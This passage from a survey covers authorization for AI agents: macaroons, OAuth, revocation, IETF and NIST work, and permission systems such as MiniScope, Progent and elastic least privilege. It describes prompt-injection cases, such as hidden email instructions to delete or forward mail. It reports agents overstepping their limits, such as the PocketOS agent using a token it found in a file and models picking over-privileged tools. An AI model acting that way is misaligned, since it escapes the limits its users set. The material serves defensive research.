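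A macaroon relies on a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a message into a short fingerprint. Nobody can produce the fingerprint without the key or work out the key from the fingerprint. The booking site starts with a secret key $k$ and a random identifier $\mathit{id}$. With caveats $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the fingerprints are

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \mathit{id}), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

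Each fingerprint is the key for the next one, and the token contains only the last:

1. The booking site gives Nora's app a macaroon with $\mathit{id}$ and $s_0$.
2. The app adds Nora's limits as $c_1$, computes $s_1$ and sends $\mathit{id}$, $c_1$ and $s_1$ to the planner. It leaves out $s_0$.
3. The planner adds limits for the payment agent as $c_2$, computes $s_2$ and sends $\mathit{id}$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $s_2$.
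4. The payment agent attaches all this to its request. The site looks up $k$, recomputes the fingerprints and compares the last one with $s_2$. Then it checks the request against $c_1$ and $c_2$.

The planner makes a separate macaroon for the search agent in the same way.

| Holder | Caveats added for this holder | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's app | None | Anything Nora can do on the site |
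| Planner | Search or pay only; at most $2,000 per payment; before 18:00 | Search, and make payments of up to $2,000 |
| Search agent | Search only; hotels in Lisbon; before 12:00 | Search for hotels in Lisbon until noon |
| Payment agent | Pay only; the chosen hotel; at most $900 per payment; before 12:10 | Pay that hotel up to $900 at a time |

Suppose the payment agent tries to spend more than $900. If it changes the figure in $c_2$, the fingerprint no longer matches. If it deletes $c_2$, it needs $s_1$, which it never received and can't compute from $s_2$. It can add a caveat that allows $5,000, but the $900 caveat still applies.

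Subramanian and Sengupta use a chain of separately signed tokens, so the service has to compare each token with the one before it to confirm that the limits narrowed. They note that this comparison depends on what is being limited. Software can easily check that $900 is less than $2,000, but it may be unable to determine whether an airport transfer falls within "travel for the weekend". A service that receives a macaroon doesn't have to compare the caveats with each other, but it still has to interpret each one.

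A caveat can also require proof from another service. Nora could require her bank's confirmation that she had approved the hotel payment. The payment agent would have to obtain the confirmation and send it with the macaroon. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party caveats their main innovation.

Only the service that holds the secret key can verify a macaroon, so Nora would need another one for a different booking site. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use it, but only within its caveats. Madden (2024) points out that standard OAuth fields such as scope, audience and expiry can serve as caveats, but that macaroons have no formal standard. That makes them harder to use between companies that haven't agreed on a format.

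The planner still has to choose sensible caveats. If it passes on its own macaroon unchanged, the payment agent can spend as much as the planner can. Some researchers have a model select the scope, and Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines this with macaroons. The macaroon then prevents later agents from widening the scope, but it can't correct one that was too wide to begin with.

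### A price limit shared by several agents

Nora's agents can overspend even if every token is narrower than the one before. A caveat is checked against one request at a time, so a limit of $900 per payment lets the payment agent pay $900 twice. If the planner sets the hotel limit at $1,500 by mistake, the token it issues is still narrower than its own, but the flights and hotel together may cost $2,600.

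To enforce the limit Nora wanted, the booking site has to keep a running total. If $x_j$ is the amount of payment $j$, it must refuse any payment that would break the condition

$$\sum_j x_j \le 2{,}000$$

across all the macaroons that descend from hers. They share an identifier, so the site can recognise them. This works as long as Nora's agents buy everything on one site.

In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a user gives a coordinating agent $5,000 for a trip to Paris, and the coordinator gives a flight agent $1,500 of it. The airline can verify that $1,500 is less than $5,000, but it can't tell how much the coordinator has promised to the agents for hotels, restaurants and cars. The coordinator has to keep track of the total, and it may get this wrong if it is misled. A payment card with a $5,000 limit would be a more reliable control, since every purchase goes through it.

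South also recommends limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. Allowing one payment of up to $900 is much stricter than allowing any number of such payments before 12:10, and the booking site can enforce the limit by marking the token as used.

### When the user cancels

Suppose Nora revokes the planner's access at 11:00. The payment agent already has its own token, which is valid until 12:10.

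A token issued through a token exchange may keep working after the original token is cancelled. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange creates no tight link between the two. A system can pass the cancellation on to the new token, but the standard leaves that choice to whoever builds the system.

South calls revocation "largely unsolved" and says it is hardest with tokens that agents narrow and pass among themselves, because the user may not know who holds one. With macaroons, Nora doesn't need a list of holders if she can reach the booking site, which can reject every macaroon with her identifier at once. If several sites accept the tokens, her app has to notify each of them, and any site that doesn't receive the message or check for one will keep accepting the tokens.

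The usual choice is between short token lifetimes and online checks. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest tokens that last about five minutes. If booking the trip takes two hours, three agents need 72 five-minute tokens (3 × 24) or six one-hour tokens. After a cancellation, an agent's five-minute token works for at most five more minutes, instead of up to an hour. But a payment takes seconds, so the agent could still spend $900 in that time.

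With an online check, the booking site asks a status service before each payment whether every token in the chain is still valid. The cancellation takes effect as soon as the service records it, but each extra link adds delay. If one check takes 50 milliseconds and the site checks the tokens of Nora, the planner and the payment agent in turn, a payment takes 150 milliseconds longer. Nora wouldn't notice that delay, but an agent making thousands of searches would lose several minutes. If the status service fails, the site has to refuse every request or accept some that it should refuse.

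Short token lifetimes are therefore enough for the search agent, which can do little harm in five minutes, while payments justify an online check. Subramanian and Sengupta mention a third method, in which the issuer publishes a compact cryptographic record of valid tokens that services can check, but they warn that it is complex to manage.

A better protection is to issue the payment token late. In their example, agents first receive tokens that allow them to hold flights and rooms but not buy them. After the user sees and approves the whole plan, the coordinator revokes these tokens and issues new ones for the bookings, with more precise amounts. If Nora cancelled before approving the plan, at most a few reservations would remain. She would have to approve one more page, but she probably wants to see the hotel before paying for it.

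Cancelling the whole chain is sometimes wrong. If Nora's friend has separately authorised the same search agent for the same weekend, the agent should keep the access the friend granted when Nora withdraws hers. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, lets a shared agent continue as long as one independent path of authorisation remains.

Revocation also can't reverse a payment. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may repeat an operation because it received no confirmation of whether the first attempt succeeded. If Nora cancels while a payment is in progress, revocation prevents a second charge, but she may have to ask the hotel to refund the first.

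### Extending OAuth or replacing its central issuers

South's white paper recommends building on existing standards, mainly OAuth and OpenID Connect. Companies already use them, and developers have tested software for renewing and revoking tokens. If each vendor invented its own identity system for agents, developers would have to connect to each one separately and deal with its particular weaknesses. South says existing standards work well when one company controls the agents and the tools, but leave large gaps when agents hand work to other companies' agents. One gap is in revocation, for which the white paper suggests the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol that lets services notify each other of security events, such as a cancellation, almost immediately.

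Subramanian and Sengupta argue that central management of agent identities won't work at the scale they expect, because agents may exist for only minutes and no single company's identity provider would have a record of them all. In their design, each agent has a decentralised identifier (DID), a name whose holder proves control of it with a private key. The agent presents capability tokens tied to this identifier, and a service can verify the chain of tokens without an account for the agent. The user can also disclose less, so a hotel might learn that a guest is travelling on business but not which flight they took.

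Subramanian and Sengupta keep the keys in a separate program, which they call a wallet, so a misled model can't print them. An attacker who controls the agent may still make it request too much from the wallet, so they suggest limiting the number of requests and having the user approve each disclosure.

The design still relies on trusted parties. Somebody runs the directory where services look up identifiers, and domain registrars control the names that help identify agents. A bank would also need to know Nora's public key before it could accept a token signed with her private key. The work is a proposal, and it leaves the final payment step to payment companies.

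The two approaches overlap more than their supporters suggest. Subramanian and Sengupta base their capability tokens on a draft extension to OAuth. South and colleagues would let an OpenID token contain a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement that a service can check without asking a central provider. They say such hybrids are often the most practical choice.

Otsuka and colleagues more firmly reject gradually extending existing systems. They say that identity systems for people have "collapsed" when used for agents, and that developers must design new ones from first principles. But their own assessment rates SPIFFE as ready for use and OAuth as partly adequate, so "collapsed" is an overstatement. They are more convincing on the lack of accountability along a chain of delegation, which none of the standards they reviewed resolves.

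Extending OAuth is the better choice for a company whose agents use its own tools, because the company's identity provider already has a record of everyone involved. Decentralised identifiers are more useful in a case like Nora's, where the agents belong to companies with no common provider. They would prove which agent sent a request, but not that its owner was honest.

### Drafts at the IETF

Several people are trying to fill these gaps through the IETF, the standards body for OAuth. Anyone can submit a draft. It expires after six months unless someone renews it, and it has no official standing until a working group adopts it and reviewers approve it. Token exchange has completed this process, but most proposals for agents are at an early stage.

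*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to use the `act` field across different kinds of token and to state what type of actor the field names. A hotel's server could then tell whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent was acting. McGuinness submitted the draft as an individual in April, and that version was due to expire on 1 November.

AIMS, another individual draft, combines existing standards into a complete design for agent identity. In April, Otsuka and colleagues found that its security sections were still marked as to be done. The Agent Authorization Profile, the draft that Subramanian and Sengupta build on, would add capability-style limits and a record of delegation to OAuth tokens. *OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users*, which South cites, would identify both the user and the agent in the token from the first step.

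The OAuth working group had adopted two related drafts by October 2025. One describes how to exchange a token from one organisation for a token at another while preserving the identity of the original user and client. It is the closest to what Nora's agents need, but the organisations must first agree to trust each other's tokens. The other specifies the identity assertion grant, which enterprise-managed authorization in MCP relies on.

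### NIST's project

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked companies for advice on many of the same problems. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company should identify agents, manage their keys, and apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. They also ask how to handle work on behalf of a user and how to trace an action back to a person's approval. If an agent combines data from several sources, they ask how a company can tell whether the user is allowed to see the result, a problem that resembles South's group chat.

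The paper proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to build working examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, but not decentralised identifiers or macaroons, although NIST invited other suggestions. These standards put the project closer to South's approach than to Subramanian and Sengupta's.

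The first phase would cover only agents inside companies, not external agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible place to start because a company can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. It also leaves Nora's problem for later, since she and the booking site have no reason yet to trust the companies behind the search and payment agents.

NIST accepted comments until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses. The session was meant to explain what NIST had learned from them and how they had shaped the project, which the announcement still described as "planned".

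## Experiments on task-sized permissions

NIST asked how companies could apply least privilege to agents with unpredictable needs. As one answer, researchers are testing software that works out the permissions for each task.

### Excess permissions and approval prompts

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures that suggest why people don't do this well by hand. The first comes from a 2022 paper by Koishybayev and colleagues, which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had excess permissions. This suggests that developers rarely trim permissions even for a fixed job, whose needs they could work out in advance. But the workflows were ordinary automation, not agents, and the percentage doesn't show how large the excess was or whether anyone misused it.

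*SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills (packages of instructions and code that an agent can load) and found that 6,590 of them, just under 10%, were over-privileged. This percentage is more relevant to agents than the one for workflows, but the two aren't comparable because *SkillScope* looks for actions that go beyond the user's task, whereas a workflow can hold a permission for years without using it.

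The 93% approval rate for a coding agent's permission prompts comes from a March 2026 post about Claude Code on Anthropic's engineering blog. Both careful and careless users could produce that rate. If 7 of every 100 prompts were for something harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 93%, and so would someone who refused seven at random without reading any. Telling the two apart would require the approval rate for harmful requests alone. Still, 93 of every 100 prompts interrupted users without changing what the agent did, which gives people a reason to stop reading them.

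### MiniScope: the smallest scopes that cover a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, put a program between the agent and the user's accounts at services such as Gmail and Slack. The agent starts with no permissions. A request then goes like this:

1. The agent writes a plan that lists the operations it wants to perform at each service.
2. MiniScope finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that permits every operation in the plan.
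3. If the agent lacks any of these scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them once, for the session or always, or can refuse.
4. MiniScope gives the agent a session token that works only with MiniScope, which keeps the user's real credentials.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes. If they permit the call, it attaches the real credential and forwards the call to the service.

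Step 2 takes some calculation because several scopes may permit the same operation. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. Suppose that a plan reads the user's events and settings, and that a hypothetical calendar service offers three scopes:

| Scope | Operations it permits | Can read events? | Can read settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit events | 6 | Yes | No |
| Change settings | 5 | No | Yes |
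| Read everything | 8 | Yes | Yes |

Software that picked the smallest scope for each operation separately would choose the first two. Together they permit 11 operations, including changes to both events and settings. The third scope permits only 8 and can't change anything. MiniScope finds it by considering the whole plan at once. Let $x_s$ be 1 if MiniScope selects scope $s$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $k_s$ be the scope's cost, which depends on how many operations it permits. MiniScope minimises

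$$\sum_s k_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \text{ permits } i} x_s \ge 1 \ \text{ for every operation } i \text{ in the plan.}$$

The number of operations a scope permits is a crude measure of its danger. A scope that permits only permanent deletion scores lower than one that permits eight kinds of reading. Developers can substitute their own scores, but somebody then has to decide how much worse deletion is than reading.

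Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications with 32 to 247 operations each, using requests that a language model invented. They compared it with an agent without limits, one that needed separate permission for each operation, and one whose scopes a second language model chose. They measured how small the permissions were, how much delay MiniScope added and how often it interrupted the user.

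On the first measure, commercial models chose optimal scopes 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. Scopes counted as optimal if they matched MiniScope's, so MiniScope scored perfectly by definition. The amount of excess permission is more informative. For requests that spanned several applications, GPT-5's scopes permitted on average 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's, and those of Qwen 3, an open model, permitted 2.19 times as many.

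MiniScope increased running time by 1% to 7%. A request across several applications took 5.23 seconds with MiniScope, 4.91 without limits, and 20.5 when a model chose the scopes. These times exclude the time users spend making decisions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Real people may behave differently, especially after many prompts.

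The researchers also used MiniScope to check the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered functions only for reading email but also requested permission to modify and delete it. It had access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

The three measures did not include task completion or blocked attacks. Zhu and colleagues argue that ordinary tasks will be unaffected because the agent stays within the permissions for its plan, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. In their example of the protection, the user wants the agent to answer an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete it. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete. The user then has to notice that the request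 includes deletion. MiniScope would not ask if the user had earlier chosen "Always allow" for the same scope, or if the hidden instruction only changed the recipient of the reply.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, limit individual tool calls, including their arguments. A rule might allow the agent to post on Slack, but only to one person. Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email:

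1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the first rules, which allow only a search for that email.
2. The agent finds the list, which asks for a summary of recent email on the user's Slack. The model proposes rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack. They widen the agent's permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting posts to that name, and Progent applies this narrower rule automatically.
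4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

An attacker may mislead the model that writes the rules as well as the agent. Progent therefore leaves one decision to an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions falls within another. If $L(R)$ is the set of calls that rules $R$ allow, Progent applies new rules $R'$ without approval only if

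$$L(R') \subseteq L(R).$$

This is attenuation within a single session. A misled model can still propose a rule that allows sending email, but the solver will classify it as widening the permissions. An approver then decides whether to allow the change. The approver may be a person, or software that always refuses or always agrees.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, in which an agent does simulated tasks while attackers try to misuse its tools. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Six other defences did worse. One hid every tool that the task didn't need but didn't restrict tool arguments, so it could only block a useful tool completely or leave it open to misuse.

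These results are stronger than they first appear, because the software approved every widening automatically. With human review, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. But the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never, for example, let the agent send money to anyone it chose. Given the 93% figure, real reviewers are likely to be less careful. The reviewer's workload was light, since only 6% of rule changes were widenings. Progent also requires extra calls to a language model, which writes the first rules and considers changing them after each tool result.

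Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a rerun of Progent with hand-written rules in which no attacks succeeded. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks. Without an unprotected agent's score in the same setup, readers can't tell how many of the banking failures Progent caused.

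| | MiniScope | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The scopes available for a plan | The tool and arguments of each call |
| Tasks completed | Not measured | About the same as without it |
| Attacks that succeeded | Not measured | 39.9% → 1.0% (AgentDojo); 70.3% → 3.9% (ASB) |
| Delay or computing cost | 1–7% more running time | Extra calls to a language model |
| Demands on the user | Confirming 18–60% of requests, in a simulation | Approving 6% of rule changes |
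| Where the limit lies | In software around the agent | In software around the agent |

In both systems, the credential that reaches the service can be as broad as before. Gmail would still accept a deletion request made with MiniScope's stored credential, so MiniScope has to block the request. An agent that finds another copy of the credential can bypass MiniScope, much as the PocketOS agent found and used a token in a file. Progent has a similar gap when it runs as a proxy, because calls to tools built into the agent don't pass through it.

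A developer could move some of these limits into the credential. MiniScope produces a list of OAuth scopes, so its software could request a token with exactly those scopes and let the service enforce them. Progent's rules are harder to move. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a bank transfer, but not the particular transfer that the user's task implies. For example, if Slack's scopes don't let an application specify the recipient, a rule about the recipient has to stay in the software.

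### Choosing the more powerful tool

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, which may be larger than the smallest set for the user's task. If the agent plans to correct one record with a tool that can rewrite the whole database, MiniScope will request permission for that tool.

Agents sometimes choose tools with more power than a task needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. All six could complete the task, but three had more power than it needed. The first call to each of the three ordinary tools returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

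Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. The highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 53 tasks, mostly after errors from ordinary tools. It chose a powerful tool first in only 5 of those tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The 30% figure therefore applies to agents whose ordinary tools have been failing, and it would probably be lower if everything worked. It also doesn't measure harm, since the powerful tools completed the tasks too. But it does show that an administrator can't rely on an agent to leave an unneeded permission unused. PocketOS's agent also turned to a broad token after an obstacle in routine work.

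### Elastic least privilege

An agent has little reason to avoid a powerful tool if there is no charge for using it. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which puts a price on permissions. It adapts a scheme for people suggested in a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. The report suggested measuring access to secret documents in tokens, with one token representing the risk of letting an average cleared employee see one document on a screen for one day.

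In the new proposal, an agent has a small set of baseline permissions that don't use any of its budget. It can lease others, up to a limit set by its owner, and these draw by the minute on the budget, which refills gradually. Leased permissions end when the lease expires, the agent returns them or the budget runs out. Reading uses 1 unit, writing 3 and administration 9, before a multiplier that depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination.

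The main forbidden combination is the one from the Agents Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to communicate externally or change something. If the session has acquired $m$ of the $n$ properties in a forbidden combination, its proximity is $\phi = m/n$ and the multiplier is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 - \phi}.$$

With one of the three properties, $\phi = 1/3$ and $s = 1/(2/3) = 1.5$. With two, $\phi = 2/3$ and $s = 1/(1/3) = 3$. With all three, the multiplier $s$ would be infinite, and the software that issues credentials refuses the request regardless of the budget.

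Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which are untrusted input, so its multiplier starts at 1.5 and reading the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the public repository adds the second property, which raises the multiplier to 3. The multiplier applies to everything the agent has leased, so reading and writing together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, and reading's share doubles to 3.

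An agent that reads for six minutes, then also writes for six more, uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units of its budget. The second rate is 14 instead of 12 because a second request soon after the first carries a surcharge. An agent that leases both permissions for 20 minutes at the start uses 240 units. The first agent saves budget by waiting to request write permission until it knows what to change.

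Charging by the minute suits some risks better than others. An agent that leases access to a private repository, copies it and gives up access within a minute pays much less than one that keeps access for an hour, although the leak is the same. Only the surcharge for repeated requests discourages an agent from copying one repository after another.

Unlike MiniScope and Progent, the proposal would put the limits in the credential. The issuer would give the tool server a short-lived, scoped credential for each lease, and services would check it the way they already check credentials. GitHub App tokens last an hour, but a lease for writing would last at most 20 minutes, so the issuer would have to revoke the token early or route requests through a proxy.

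Nobody has tested whether the whole scheme works. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that agents may ignore the prices or save budget by leaving tasks unfinished.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They reused the 544 tasks with eight models and added a label to each tool. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager. A tool that used the normal personnel process was labelled "write, cost 3/10", and one that edited the database directly was labelled "administer, cost 8/10".

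The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave a tool's typical response time had no such effect, so the reduction came from the information about privilege. But on most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until each ordinary tool had failed once, even though retrying any of them would have worked. The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer least privilege. In the best result, the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

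That is a large improvement for a few words of text, but the problem remained in nearly half the tasks. The agents had no budget to protect and could ignore the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how a real price would affect their choices.

### When the scope doesn't fit

Software that derives permissions from a task can make them too narrow. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks in which a strict list of approved payees blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee. Task completion without attacks fell from 100% to 80%. In the MiniScope experiments, models sometimes chose scopes that were insufficient for the plan, especially for Outlook. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to confusing names such as `Mail.ReadWrite`, which sounds as if it includes everything `Mail.Read` permits but doesn't in their reconstruction.

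When a permission is too narrow, the task stops, the user complains, and somebody widens it. An overly broad permission is harder to notice because nobody complains until something goes wrong. Most corrections therefore widen permissions, which may be part of the reason so many GitHub workflows had permissions they didn't need.

The user's request can also be ambiguous. "Sort out my inbox" might or might not include deleting messages. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated prompt may lead the software to set broader permissions than the user intended. Progent limits this danger by writing its first rules from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote. The protection is weaker if the user pastes a stranger's text into the request.

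A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Suppose an agent can find a free hour either by reading all of the user's calendars or by reading and editing one of them. Neither set contains the other. MiniScope chooses between such options by cost, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-cost option is unique. If two options tie, the choice between them may be arbitrary, although the user might care a great deal which one the agent gets.

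### Harmful actions that remain possible

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo count successful attacks, which becomes less useful as models improve. In the *aiAuthZ* test, two models from 2026 resisted all 20 attacks without outside defences, so limiting payments could not lower the count, and it prevented a fifth of the tasks from being completed. But an unrestricted agent could still pay anyone, and resisting 20 attacks of one known style is little evidence that it would resist a new one.

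Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend that evaluations also examine the unauthorised effects that an agent could still cause. Benchmarks are well suited to this because their designers know every simulated tool. They could send each harmful call to the permission check without involving a model and count how many get through. The unused authority is $E \setminus N$, where $E$ is the agent's effective authority and $N$ is the set of permissions that the task needs. For the summary of GitHub issues, a classic token leaves roughly 1,998 unneeded combinations of tool and repository, while a token for the two read-only tools leaves none. If the model resisted every attack, both tokens would have the same number of successful attacks.

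*CreepScope* (2026) also studies permissions that an agent keeps after it has finished using them, and distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping least privilege throughout a task. The elastic proposal suggests a measure that combines a permission's power with how long the agent holds it. In the build repair, read permission has a power of 1 and write permission a power of 3. The patient agent holds read permission for 12 minutes and write permission for 6, for a total of 12 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 30 power-minutes. The agent that holds both permissions for 20 minutes uses 20 × (1 + 3) = 80, even if it makes the same change to the code.

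Someone has to choose weights for these measures, since permission to delete a customer database shouldn't count the same as permission to read a public file. A system can also satisfy them easily by refusing everything, because an agent with no permissions has no unused authority, but that agent completes no tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends also measuring wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users.
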